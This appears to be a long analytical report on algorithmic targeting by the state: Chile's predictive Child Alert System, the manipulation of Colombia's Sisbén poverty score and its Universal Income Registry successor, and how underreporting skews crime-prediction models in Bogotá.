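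The ministry released nothing on how the model performed in the offices. Valderrama also asked what shares of children had scores that rose, fell or stayed the same over six months, and officials said they did not have these figures. The figures would have been hard to interpret anyway, because unusually high scores tend to fall later even if the child gets no help, and a successful referral creates new official records that might push a score up.

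### The tool came before the offices

Piñera's 2017 manifesto already included the alert system. In September 2018 the Undersecretariat for Social Assessment, the part of the ministry that runs the tool, put the model out to tender. It awarded the contract on 26 October. By then it had already placed a first order with a software firm, Actis, to maintain and extend the wider system. The first municipality signed an agreement to open an office in March 2019. A ministry document from 2018 described the offices almost entirely as a way to respond to the system's alerts.

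The ministry was buying a way to find children before it had decided what staff would do for them. This may be one reason the target fitted the programme poorly. Nobody had yet written the guidelines for the four-month family plans, so the builders could not choose an outcome that such a plan was likely to change.

As the offices took shape, the score became a smaller part of the system. "Child Alert System" came to mean a case management platform with family files, care plans, a calendar for home visits and a map of local services. Between October 2018 and September 2020, the ministry ordered work on the platform from two software firms for about 7,500 UF, an inflation-linked unit. This was roughly 210 million pesos at the time, compared with 159 million for the model. The coordinator's screen showed the risk score in one column, beside alerts from the early childhood programme Chile Crece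 Contigo and "territorial alerts" that local professionals in fields such as health and education entered. Later documents describe the score as supporting the offices' own information.

The predictive tool was the largest source of children in the programme, although Valderrama calls it "just another input". According to the ministry, the tool had identified 56.8 percent of the children in the programme in November 2020, Chile Crece Contigo 32 percent and local professionals 11.2 percent. These figures count only children whose families had accepted help. The tool's share of first contacts was even higher if families refused more often after an unexpected call than after a referral from a teacher or nurse. Coordinators could depart from the ranking, but no published figure shows how often they did.

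The other two routes could identify children whom the model missed, which partly addresses the concern about false negatives. Valderrama also worries about a feedback loop in which high scores in poor neighbourhoods lead to more visits, which produce more alerts, which raise the scores again. The model did not use the territorial alerts at the time, so this loop could not occur directly, but a visit could still lead to a referral that was recorded in files the model did use.

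### Accuracy among the children who stayed on the list

The offices had a good reason to pass over children in SENAME's network or the courts, because other services were already responsible for them. But the rule did not suit a model whose success at predicting separations came in large part from SENAME's records.

The ministry described the rule in two ways. In one version, the offices excluded children who had used SENAME programmes and had a court protection order. In the other, the software removed any child who was in the court system or appeared to be in SENAME's network. If children with closed SENAME cases stayed on the list, their old records still helped to rank them. Their parents' records would also help, because the predictors covered the family's programmes as well as the child's. If the rule removed every child with any SENAME history, the model had to rank the rest mainly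 on school, household and neighbourhood data.

No published figure gives the model's accuracy for the children who remained. The builders tested the model without SENAME predictors, but that test still included all the children. The inference below is based on the overall results and is not Valderrama's.

Since the AUC compares one case with one non-case at a time, the overall figure is an average over all the cases. Suppose that a share k of the separated children were already in the network, and that few other children were. Then

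overall AUC ≈ k × (AUC for cases in the network) + (1 − k) × (AUC for cases outside it)

The single model's overall AUC was about 0.94. Suppose it ranks the cases in the network correctly 99 percent of the time. If k, the share of cases in the network, is 0.6, the AUC for the other cases is (0.94 − 0.594) ÷ 0.4, or about 0.87. If k is 0.8, it is (0.94 − 0.792) ÷ 0.2, or 0.74. Both values of k are invented. An AUC of 0.74 is still clearly better than guessing, but the model would be much worse at finding unknown children than one would expect from its overall AUC.

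### Consent to "targeting"

The ministry scored the girl before a case manager contacted her parents. The case manager could ask an adult to sign a consent form, which let the ministry add "any other data necessary for the targeting of services" to the family's information. The form did not mention predictions, risk scores or ranked lists. In Chile, targeting had usually meant ranking households by their social and economic position, so a parent could reasonably think the form was about eligibility for benefits.

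Officials may also have had a legal reason for using the word. Chile's 1999 privacy law lets a public body process personal data without consent if the matter is within its powers, as Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) explains. Another law gives the social development ministry the power to define targeting instruments for social programmes. Valderrama suspects that officials used the word to bring the model under that power. If that worked, the ministry did not need a parent's permission to calculate the score, and the consent form covered only what came afterwards.

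The system's builders wrote that running an algorithm could be seen as an additional action that needs its own consent, but they considered this less relevant in Chile, where people joining the Social Registry of Households had for decades let the state use their data to rank them. This argument is weak because the registry covered only about three-quarters of the population, and the system also used data on families who had never joined. And a parent who agrees to an income ranking to get a benefit has not agreed to a forecast about a child.

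The builders also recommended letting families opt out of the tool. Under the pilot's rules, a family could refuse the visit, but Valderrama describes no way to refuse the scoring.

It is unclear how families felt about being contacted. Valderrama found no procedure for repairing a conflict that the call had started at home, other than closing the case. The ministry surveyed families about their satisfaction at the end of their care plan, so the survey would have missed parents who were offended and refused at the start.

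### Refusals and evaluations during the pilot

When Valderrama asked about the model's performance, officials at the Undersecretariat for Children replied that it was complicated to give out information about a tool they had not yet fully consolidated. They used the pilot's status to justify refusing interviews and withholding performance figures and details of the external evaluations. The pilot had been running for more than a year and a half, and other officials told Valderrama that they had not significantly modified the model and that improving it was not a priority. These facts weaken two reasonable grounds for withholding information, that early results can mislead and that a ministry may not want to defend a model it is about to change. Valderrama argues that a test period is when outsiders most need to see how a system works.

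The ministry also refused to provide a breakdown by sex, age, social class, migrant status or disability of the children the system flagged, because this might identify them. That is a real concern in a small town with only one or two such children, but it doesn't explain why officials withheld totals for the whole pilot, which was serving 3,354 children by August 2020. Those totals would have allowed a first check on whether the system singled out particular groups.

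Three outside evaluations were planned or under way. Officials told Valderrama that they had used money from the Inter-American Development Bank to hire Eticas, a Spanish consultancy, to look for bias in the ranked lists. The World Bank was evaluating how the ministry had set up the pilot offices. The United Nations Development Programme had agreed to study the programme's effects on families, especially those of family therapy.

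Valderrama's March 2021 account contains no findings from the three reviews because the World Bank had not finished, the United Nations study had not started, and Valderrama could not learn the criteria or results of the Eticas audit. It is unclear what the three eventually found. The development bank's 2022 audit guide is a general manual, though it is easily mistaken for the Chilean audit because its author, Aránguiz Villagrán, thanks Eticas for early discussions.

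Of the three, only the Eticas audit was meant to examine the score. The United Nations study could show that therapy helps families without showing whether the model had sent the right families to therapy. To test the model's contribution, the ministry could have let some offices use the ranking while others relied on referrals from schools and clinics, then compared how much the children in each group benefited.

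It is also unclear how open the ministry is now. In September 2025, inspectors from the Consejo para la Transparencia, Chile's freedom of information authority, posed as ordinary citizens and asked 18 public bodies, including the Undersecretariat for Social Assessment, about their automated systems. The undersecretariat asked for more time and answered within the extended deadline, but it runs several systems, and its answer may not have concerned the one for children.

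### The evidence from Allegheny County

The case for trying something like the Child Alert System was strong. According to CHRGJ's *Technology & Human Rights*, critics had spent a decade attacking Chile's limited protections for children, and calls for the state to do more were growing. SENAME mostly served children whose rights had already been violated. The builders argued that a model could score every child cheaply and consistently, so that a small preventive service could start with the families at highest risk. They also recommended many of the safeguards that critics later asked for, including an evaluation during the pilot, public documents about the tool's effectiveness and state ownership of the code.

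Supporters can also point to Vaithianathan's earlier tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool of 2016. When somebody calls Allegheny County's hotline about a child, the tool scores the case to help staff decide whether to investigate. Like the Chilean model, it predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. In 2020 Vaithianathan and co-workers found from hospital records that children with the highest scores had more hospital visits for injuries than children with lower scores.

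That result matters for Chile because it tests the label against evidence from outside the child protection system. It suggests that a model trained on separations can detect some real danger to children, as well as the habits of courts and social workers. The builders of the Chilean model could not run the same check because they had no hospital records.

The Allegheny finding still doesn't show that the Chilean score works. Allegheny scored only people connected to a call raising a concern, whereas Chile scored children in general, most of whom nobody had ever reported. Removal from home is much rarer in the general population, so the same AUC would mean far more false alarms. Chilean judges and records also differ from those in Pennsylvania, and the offices removed from their lists the children with the most information in the child protection files.

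The two tools also support different decisions. Allegheny's staff must decide how to respond to each hotline call, and the score may help them decide better. Chile's offices used the score to contact families they would not otherwise have contacted. Evidence that a score improves the handling of hotline calls cannot show whether an unexpected offer of help benefits a family.

The county was also far more open. Valderrama notes that Vaithianathan's earlier projects in Allegheny and New Zealand produced public documents and academic articles, and received thorough independent evaluations of their ethics and impact. Chile could have done the same whether or not the model transferred well.

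### A permanent place in the law

The pilot lasted so long partly because Congress had not passed the law that would create the offices. Congress eventually passed it as Law 21.430, which took effect in stages from March 2022. Article 66(c) requires the offices to detect risks to children's rights in good time, using a targeting instrument and considering what endangers and what protects each child. Supreme Decree 8 of 2022, published in February 2023, regulates that instrument.

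Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información* (2026), the text of Resolution 144, makes the targeting instrument one of five components of a national information system on children. Another component, a platform called GSL Niñez, holds the offices' case files. Staff may generally process a child's data on the platform only after the child has entered an office, but the resolution exempts the targeting instrument, so officials can process data about children whose families have had no contact with the office. The resolution cites children's right under Law 21.430 to prevent the processing of their data, within the limits of existing legislation, but sets out no procedure for a family that objects to the targeting instrument.

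The resolution also provides for periodic audits or access to usage logs, so that officials can check who has consulted personal data and whether it is secure. Users must sign a confidentiality agreement every year and lose access after 45 days without logging in. These measures help protect against snooping, but they do not test whether the instrument ranks the right children first.

Resolution 144 does not name the Child Alert System, and it leaves the instrument's details to Decree 8. It therefore does not show whether the offices still use the 2019 model or whether the target is still family separation. The data behind the model must have changed, because SENAME has closed and other agencies now keep the records that supplied the label and 75 of the predictors. If the ministry kept the old model, it had to decide how the new programmes corresponded to the old ones, and those decisions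 could change children's scores even if nobody chose a new target.

The pilot offices worked only on prevention, but since August 2024 local offices have been able to order protection measures themselves, including entry into a specialized programme, as long as the measure does not separate the child from the family. This weakens the argument that a high score leads only to a voluntary offer. There is no evidence that a high score triggers an order, but parents who get an unexpected call must now decide whether to open the door to an office that has this power, and some may feel that they cannot safely refuse. Offices told the children's ombudsman that fear of ending up in court was still the main reason families engaged with them.

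### More children found than staff can help

*Balance inicial a la implementación de las Oficinas Locales de la Niñez* (2025), by Chile's children's ombudsman, the Defensoría de la Niñez, draws on a survey answered by 123 of the 200 offices open in April 2024 and on workshops in 14 of the country's 16 regions. By the end of 2024, offices had opened in 276 municipalities, home to almost 3.6 million children. The ombudsman praises their teams' great effort under difficult conditions. Offices across the country reported too little money and too few case managers. Many staff were on temporary contracts without the rights of permanent employees, which contributed to high turnover. One office with a single case manager expected a bottleneck once it took on the new protection powers.

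A ranked list can include far more children than local offices have the staff to help. If each case manager handles 40 cases at a time and each plan lasts four months, one person can help about 120 children a year. Five percent of the children in the covered municipalities is about 179,000, so offering all of them a plan would take roughly 1,500 case managers. The actual number could differ, since many families would refuse and the ministry may use a different cutoff. In practice, the threshold is the point at which an office runs out of staff, so two children with the same score can be treated differently because one lives in a town with more case managers.

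The specialized programmes that offices can send children to are also full. In 2023, 44.8 percent of court-ordered protection measures were waiting for a place. According to the protection service's figures, 76 percent of the children in or waiting for its diagnostic programmes were on the waiting list. The service requires this diagnosis before specialized treatment, so a child an office identifies early can still wait a long time for help. Offices also reported that schools and health centres were slow to cooperate, and that children could not get the mental health care they needed.

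If an office's case managers can help only 120 of the 1,000 children who might need them, a good ranking matters more than it would if there were room for everyone. But a better ranking does not create places in therapy. Nearly half of the measures that judges had already ordered were still waiting to be carried out, so searching for more children who might one day need such a measure could simply make the queue longer. The ombudsman found that urgent protection work was already crowding out the offices' preventive work, which the score was supposed to guide.

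The technology has not made up for the shortage of staff. Offices complained that the GSL platform kept going offline, supplied information of little use to them and had no way to follow a family's care plan. Following care plans had been one of the main functions of the expanded Child Alert System.

Law 21.430 requires the ministry to open all the offices within five years, by March 2027, and calls for an outside evaluation of how it sets them up. In March 2025 the ombudsman was still urging the government to create an independent body for this evaluation. The evaluation could follow children from the ranked list to the service they received and record how long each child waited.

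## Colombia: a poverty score that people learned to change

Since 1994, Colombia has used a poverty score called Sisbén, short for the System for the Identification of Potential Beneficiaries of Social Programmes. Scoring began with an interview at the family's home, so a family could distort its answers and a local official could alter them afterwards. Families in Chile could do little to influence their score because the state calculated it from its own files.

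*Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez, 2020), a study for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, reports that 18 national programmes relied on Sisbén by 2020. Each programme set its own threshold on a scale from 0 (poorest) to 100. Under the third version of the score, the main cash transfers went to families with about 30 points or less. The limit was 39 for Colombia Mayor, a payment to poor older people, and in the fifties for subsidized health insurance. Programmes therefore used the same score to judge a family's need for cash, an older person's need for a pension and a sick person's need for medical care.

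### Judging poverty by what a family owns

Officials cannot simply ask for payslips, because 47 percent of working Colombians had informal jobs in 2019. They use a proxy means test, which estimates how well off a household is from traits an interviewer can see or check, such as the building materials, the number of children and the adults' schooling. In the usual form of this test, analysts take a survey that measured income in a sample of households and fit an equation such as

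log income per person = β₀ + β₁ × (years of schooling) + β₂ × (owns a washing machine) + … + error

They then apply the weights β to every household that asks for help. Two households with the same traits get the same estimate, even if one earns twice as much as the other.

The first Sisbén used a simpler score, a weighted average of the answers to about 24 questions on utilities, housing, education and the make-up of the household, including its reported income. The National Planning Department meant the score to reflect long-term living conditions, so that one bad month would not change it. But nobody could calculate how often the score was wrong, because it was an index and did not predict anything that could be measured later.

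According to Universidad de los Andes, the second version, from 2003, tightened the controls and began a conceptual change that the third version completed. Both versions measured standard of living, but their scores are not directly comparable. A family whose circumstances stayed the same could therefore get a different score under a new version.

### A jump at 47 points

In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover examined the records of 25.8 million people whom municipalities interviewed for the first Sisbén between 1994 and 2003. They kept about 18 million of them, who lived in the poorer neighbourhoods of towns and cities. An urban family with 47 points or less could get subsidized health insurance, then the main benefit. The national government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality decided when to hold interviews and processed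 the answers itself.

Some time after July 1997, the planning department explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998, there was no reliable jump in the number of people at the threshold of 47 points. From 1998, far more people scored just below the threshold than just above it, and this gap grew until 2003.

The files contained every answer, so Camacho and Conover could recalculate the scores. Most matched the recorded totals, so the false information was generally in the answers, not in a lower total typed over the real one. Some exceptions were cruder, such as the 14,354 families, most of them in eight municipalities, who had zero points on every component.

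They also looked for families whose results on all four parts of the score matched those of another family in the same municipality and month, and flagged the places and months where this was most common. They found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, of whom 97 percent were below the threshold, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. These people came from different neighbourhoods, but all had 31 points, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry worker. This is better evidence against officials than the jump itself, which families could also have caused if somebody had leaked the formula to them.

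Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. Surveys suggest that roughly nine million people should have qualified. If all of them also had qualifying scores, then 3 million of the 12 million qualifying scores, or a quarter, were false. Camacho and Conover call the three million a "back of the envelope" figure, and the suspicious records they could identify individually amount to only about a seventh of it.

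### Interviews and elections

Local politicians used Sisbén to win votes even before they knew the formula. Interviews surged before mayoral elections, especially in 1997, when many residents thought an interview was enough to qualify. The surges ended after 1998, when people were learning that they also needed a low score. In the published abstract, Camacho and Conover describe the timing of interviews as strategic and the lowering of scores as corrupt.

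Their model explains the switch. A mayor chooses n, the share of interviews to hold before the election, and p, the share of people above the threshold whose scores to lower. Both win votes, and both become more costly the more the mayor does. Write F for the share of people at or below the threshold, η for the cost of timing interviews and c for the cost of cheating. The mayor's best choice then satisfies

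p ÷ n = ((1 − F) ÷ F) × (η ÷ c)

Knowing the formula made cheating easier, which lowered c. If c halves, cheating doubles relative to well-timed interviews. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's candidate or run for another office later.

The model also predicts more cheating where an extra vote is worth more. Camacho and Conover measured the jump in each municipality in the six months before the elections of 1997, 2000 and 2003. Where the previous election had been one standard deviation closer, the jump was 0.18 standard deviations larger. They found no link in the six months before the campaign or in the same months of the previous year, when it should also have appeared if competitive towns were simply more generous with scores. They also found smaller jumps in places with more community organizations and newspaper readers, though the differences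 were slight and could reflect other features of the towns.

They tested several innocent explanations for the jump:

- The formula might simply produce more scores below 47 than above it. They counted about 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump there.
- Poverty might have risen in the 1999 recession, when the economy shrank by 4.2 percent. But when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1997 and 2003, the scores passed smoothly through 47.
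- Municipalities might have become better at finding poor people, or poorer municipalities might have held their interviews later. But the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant outside election periods, and the municipalities holding them did not become poorer over time.

Better targeting would also move the whole distribution towards lower scores, but it would not create a sharp drop at a single score in the year after officials learned the formula.

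The extent of the harm from the cheating is less clear. Officials lowered scores but did not raise them, so nobody lost eligibility directly. People with exactly 47 points had an average income of about $49 a month in 1993, adjusted for purchasing power, compared with $36 for those with 25 points or less and $682 for those with 75 or more. If most of the altered scores belonged to people just above the threshold, the money still went to people who were poor by most standards. But that money was no longer available for poorer people, and local politicians had a reason to choose recipients for their votes.

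### Changed answers and changed circumstances

Sisbén is a clear case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to stop tracking its aim once people or systems optimize for it. When the planning department tested the questions in a survey in 1993, no benefit depended on the answers and people had no reason to lie. Once a score of 47 qualified people for health insurance, answers to the same questions became a less reliable guide to how people lived.

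People can lower their score by changing their answers or their circumstances. Suppose a family has 50 points, four of them for owning a washing machine. If a clerk falsely records that it has no washing machine, its score falls to 46. If the family gives the machine to a cousin and starts washing by hand, its score also falls to 46, and the record is true, but the family is hardly poorer. If the father loses his job and sells the machine to buy food, the score falls to 46 as its designers intended.

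An inspector who visits the home can catch a clerk's false entry, but not a family that gave away an appliance to look poorer. To prevent that, designers have to use traits that are hard to change or closely tied to poverty. It is particularly unwise to count something that is good for people, such as a formal job, against them. Some parents may turn down a formal job to keep a benefit, and lose both the pay and the pension contributions.

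The evidence from Colombia is mainly about changed answers. Camacho and Conover also mention stories of people hiding or moving their possessions, and of families borrowing and lending children for the interview. Even a home visit may not reveal this last deception, because the borrowed child is in the house at the time. Nobody has measured how many families changed the way they lived to get a lower score.

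### Keeping the formula secret

For the second Sisbén, the government wrote a new questionnaire, kept the formula secret, and restricted interviews and the award of benefits in certain municipalities before elections. The cliff had appeared right after officials learned the formula, so secrecy was a natural response. But the planning department had given the formula to the people who controlled data entry. It could have tackled the problem more directly by processing the answers centrally and searching for duplicates, as Camacho and Conover did.

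Secrecy is also only a partial solution, because anyone can guess that a better house raises the score. Camacho and Conover cite research by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents manipulation by individuals under the second Sisbén, whose formula was secret. A secret formula makes it harder to aim for a particular threshold, but people who cannot aim precisely leave no sharp drop in the distribution of scores, so their cheating is also harder to detect.

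Families bear most of the harm, because they cannot contest a score that they cannot check. The fourth version has a website where people can look up the information recorded about them, ask for an interview and update their data, according to a presentation published by CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region. A mother can use it to see that an interviewer recorded a washing machine she does not own, but she cannot tell whether correcting this would make her eligible, whether the software added up her points correctly or whether the weights are fair to a family like hers.

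Mistakes in the calculation do happen. For about 11 percent of people in the first Sisbén, the recorded result for household make-up did not match their answers. Most of these errors concerned income measured in minimum wages, and they occurred in 720 municipalities. Camacho and Conover, who found the errors because they had the formula, suspect that local staff entered the wrong minimum wage, by accident or on purpose. Such an error can affect every family in a town, and no family could find it by rereading its own answers.

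Secrecy may also restrict families more than officials. A second website lets municipal staff see each household's answers and classification. With data on enough households, a capable official could estimate the weights statistically, whereas a family sees only its own case.

When Fundación Karisma asked for the studies and variables behind Sisbén IV, the planning department refused. It argued that disclosure could lead people to falsify their information and could compromise "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country". Evidence from the first Sisbén supports the concern about fraud, but the stability argument is much weaker, since three million altered scores had cost only about 7 percent of one part of the budget. Colombia's Constitutional Court has since ruled on public access to government algorithms.

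The government could have let independent researchers test the current formula under a confidentiality agreement, and published each formula once a new version replaced it. It could also have given families who were refused a benefit the right to a recalculation by someone outside the planning department. Families still could not have disputed the weights, but these measures would have caught arithmetical errors without revealing how to reach the threshold.

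### Sisbén IV: from living standards to income

The planning department designed the fourth version in 2016 because the score seemed to be tracking poverty less closely. Surveys showed poverty falling, while the share of people with scores below 50 was rising. The department concluded that Sisbén lacked a measure of "income-generating capacity", so it added questions about earnings, spending and benefits and changed the formula to predict household income. Sisbén IV places people in four groups: A for extreme poverty, B for moderate poverty, C for vulnerable people and D for those who are neither poor nor vulnerable.

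Lopez sees the new target as an attempt to reduce the number of people who could claim benefits, and stresses that predicting income is different from verifying it. The drift doesn't clearly support either side, because it could have been caused by cheating, by growing numbers of poor people joining the database, or by families keeping old, shabby houses as their pay rose.

One clear advantage of the new target is that analysts can compare predicted income with income measured in a survey and publish how often the model puts a poor family in the wrong group, which they could not do with an index. But earning capacity is not the same as income. An unemployed teacher with a degree may have a high earning capacity and no income this month.

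The department also planned to check people's answers against at least 34 public and private databases, covering subjects such as pensions, taxes, property and phone bills. In an earlier comparison with pension and health records, it had marked 653,000 cases "under verification" because the people appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. A 2017 decree lists nine grounds for this status, including unexplained changes to a person's information and unreported changes in living conditions. The local authority then has to tell the person, and either removes the record or requests a new interview. These checks are well suited to finding false answers, but they can also flag families whose circumstances really have changed.

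One of the private sources was the credit rating company Experian, which signed an agreement with the department in August 2018. Its product Quanto estimates a person's income and gives a likely range. In return for its data, Experian could use non-confidential information from Sisbén to develop credit services for poor people. It accepted no liability for the quality of the data it supplied. If Quanto's estimate differs from the income a street trader declares, the trader may be lying or the estimate may be wrong. A match between the two proves little if both depend on similar traits.

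The department defended data matching as a way to use public money efficiently and tailor benefits to each person's needs. Lopez objects that the system's focus had shifted from identifying the poor to identifying liars. The sworn declaration on the new form supports this view, since people face exclusion and legal action under it if a database contradicts them. However, the department also planned to extend Sisbén to about 80 percent of the population, which could bring in poor families that earlier rounds had missed. After a submission from Karisma and Privacy International, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty urged that a Sisbén classification not lead to automatic or immediate exclusion.

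### The Universal Income Registry

Law 2294 of 2023 created a successor, the Universal Income Registry (Registro Universal de Ingresos, or RUI), as the only targeting instrument for all social programmes. Horacio Coral, an official at the planning department, told Más Colombia that the registry "seeks to make an estimate of household income", although its name suggests a record of what everyone earns.

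*Por el cual se adiciona el Capítulo 6 al Título 8*, the Presidencia de la República de Colombia's January 2024 draft of a decree to implement the law, describes how the registry would classify people by their household's income per person. The registry would first use income recorded through social security contributions and taxes. Without such records, it would use other official data about the household, and if those were missing too, what the household declares about itself at least once a year. For households without recorded income, the planning department would use a national household survey to estimate their capacity to earn. The final decree, published by the civil service department Función Pública, also lets the planning department combine official records with what people declare.

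The registry therefore replaces a proxy with a figure much closer to real income for formal workers, but it is still a proxy means test for informal workers. Suppose two households each have 400,000 pesos a month per person, and a programme's limit is 450,000. One lives on a formal wage, so the registry has the right figure and the household qualifies. The other sells food in the street and lives in a solid house that a grandfather built. If the model estimates its income at 500,000 pesos per person, it does not qualify. The model can also underestimate the income of a prosperous trader who is paid in cash, and the trader then qualifies by mistake.

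New sources of data may bring new proxies. In July 2026, *¿Recibe dinero por Nequi?* (Sanchez, 2026) reported that the government would take into account money people receive through Nequi, a payment app, and similar platforms. Some of this money is income, but some is a repaid loan or the neighbours' share of a water bill. People could also respond by asking for cash. Because observed income is harder to fake than an answer in a household survey, people have a stronger reason to change their circumstances, for example by working without a contract.

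Income per person also leaves out some of what the older index tried to capture. A family with a disabled child may need more money than its neighbours to live equally well. If the registry is updated quickly from official records, it can help a family soon after a parent loses a job, but it may also cut off a family because of a two-month work contract.

### A difficult start in 2026

By mid-2026 the registry was due to match data from 47 public bodies, according to *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal* (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026). A decree of 26 June set the national start for 1 August and gave people already in Sisbén a transition period until 31 October. *Presidente Abelardo De la Espriella fortalece y conserva el Sisbén en Colombia* (Narvaez Eraso, 2026) quotes the planning department's director, Natalia Irene Molina, as saying that official records would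 strengthen Sisbén's data so that no household in real need would miss out.

The new classification, by contrast, could have ended benefits for about half of the families receiving the cash transfer Renta Ciudadana and a VAT refund, according to *Gobierno aplaza la implementación del RUI hasta 2027 y mantiene el Sisbén* (Erazo Velasquez, 2026). In August alone, the planning department received more than 112,000 complaints and requests. By the end of that month, officials were reviewing the registry and had moved the next payments to September, according to *Registro Universal de Ingresos (RUI) en Colombia está bajo revisión* (Chapal Villota, 2026).

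On 7 September the department was preparing a decree to keep Sisbén until 31 July 2027 and start the registry that August, after recalibrating its models and data links. It is unclear whether the government has signed the decree. In October, *Sisbén* (Ojeda, 2026) still described the move to the registry as under way.

*¿El Sisbén sigue en pie?* (Rios, 2026) attributes the complaints to classification errors, but neither the complaints nor the threatened losses show how accurate the registry is. Some families may have had higher incomes than Sisbén estimated. Others may have lost eligibility because a programme's limit did not suit the new scale. The draft decree left each agency to set its own limit after studying the effects. Interviewing a random sample of the reclassified families about their income and spending would help to separate these explanations. Keeping Sisbén also has a drawback,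 because its algorithm plays a part in the failure of Renta Ciudadana and Colombia Mayor to reach many people who could receive them, according to an Amnesty International analysis that *Sisbén* (Rodríguez Rincón, 2026) reported on in December.

Families may find errors in the registry harder to correct than errors in a Sisbén interview. The registry draws on the Social Household Registry, a database that can include facts the state has inferred as well as those it has recorded. *Decreto 890 de 2022* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2022) lets people look up the information held about them online, but they have to request any correction from the agency that manages the original record. A cleaner whose former employer still reports paying her would have to persuade the agency that holds the payroll data to correct it, and she might go without the benefit until it did.

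## Bogotá and Montevideo: crime reports as a stand-in for crime

Sisbén's records became less reliable because people had a reason to give officials false information. Police records of crime are instead incomplete, because most victims don't report to the police. In a 2014 survey in Bogotá, the share of crime victims who had gone to the police averaged 22.7 percent across the city's districts. Software that forecasts crime from police records has no data on unreported crimes unless officers discovered them themselves.

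### From past reports to patrols

Place-based crime prediction scores areas instead of people. Analysts divide a city into small squares, and software uses the place and time of past crimes to estimate how many crimes each square will have on the next day or shift. The software ranks the squares, and the top ones are known as hot spots. Police patrol as many hot spots as they have officers for, hoping that visible officers will deter crime.

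The best-known commercial product, the American software PredPol, adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate in one area at time t:

rate(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over all past crimes there, at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the expected rate by θω, and this increase fades at rate ω. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.02 expected crimes a day at first and half as much after a week. The reasoning is that burglars return to places they know and gangs retaliate.

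Every tᵢ in the formula comes from a police record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) explains that most crimes enter the police database only if somebody reports them and the police record the report. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisals, know the offender or think the matter too trivial. Some police officers have discouraged victims from filing complaints to keep the figures for serious crime low. Ensign and colleagues conclude that PredPol predicts where people will report incidents or officers will discover them, not where crime will happen. As with diabetes in the villages, an area's score reflects its real rate multiplied by the chance that a case gets recorded.

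### Why victims' reports do not remove the problem

Early critics of PredPol focused on records that the police create themselves. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac used drug crime records from Oakland, California, to simulate such a system, and found that it would concentrate patrols in the city's minority neighbourhoods. PredPol's makers replied that they did not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations.

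This is a reasonable answer to the criticism about arrests. By choosing whom to search, officers decide which drug offences enter the records, but they have much less influence over whether a robbed shopkeeper calls the police. Victims' willingness to report can still vary from place to place, and it varies a great deal between crimes. In the United States in 2018, victims reported 63 percent of robberies, 38 percent of simple assaults and 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults.

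Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether differences in reporting rates between places are enough to mislead a model trained only on victims' reports. They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce had published survey results by district, which is rare. The survey asks roughly 10,000 randomly selected people in the city's 19 urban districts whether they have been victims of a crime that year and, if so, whether they reported it. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 percent of residents had been victims in the first half of 2014, and 13 to 33 percent of those victims had told the police.

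If 100 crimes happen in the district of Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims report, the police hear of about 28. In Usaquén, where 13 percent report, it would take about 215 crimes for the police to hear of the same number.

### The Bogotá simulation

There is no record of where Bogotá's unreported crimes took place, so the researchers simulated a complete set of crimes for the city. They used a PredPol-type model to generate six years of crimes on a map of Bogotá, then kept enough in each district to match its population and victimization rate. To save computing time, they used a fortieth of the real population. They then made a second dataset of reported crimes by randomly deleting crimes until the share left in each district matched the reporting rate found in surveys.

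The researchers trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones, using about four years of data for each. Both models had the same form as the model that generated the crimes, so a poor choice of model could not explain the errors. For each of the next 189 days, the models ranked one-kilometre squares and flagged the top 50, about 5.7 percent of the city's area. The researchers repeated the whole process 50 times with newly generated crimes.

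The model trained on all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate, 20.4 percent of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy got 126.1 percent, or an average of 3.3 too many each day.

Akpinar and colleagues also looked at how much real crime a square needed before the model flagged it. For each day and district, they took the flagged square with the least real crime. The last column of this table gives the average, in simulated crimes per square per day:

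| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Least real crime in a flagged square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |

Because of the reduced population, only the ratios between these figures apply to the real city. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy. With the model trained on all crimes, the figure was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots.

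The gap is wider than the difference in reporting, since Kennedy's victims report only about 1.9 times as often as those in Rafael Uribe Uribe. Chance may explain part of the rest, because the measure is based on the least deserving flagged square, and a district with many flagged squares is more likely to include one flagged by luck.

A much simpler model, which forecasts crime in each square from a weighted average of that square's own recent crimes, produced similar disparities, so buying better software would not have solved the problem.

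### Correcting for reporting rates

Dividing each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate brought the predicted number of hot spots in most districts closer to the true number, but the model often flagged the wrong squares within a district.

Suppose one square in Usaquén has 20 crimes and another has 10. At a reporting rate of 13 percent, the police would expect 2.6 and 1.3 reports, but they could easily get one report from the first square and two from the second. Dividing these counts by 0.13 gives estimates of about 8 and 15 crimes, which puts the squares in the wrong order. The square with 10 crimes would have more reports than the other about one time in six.

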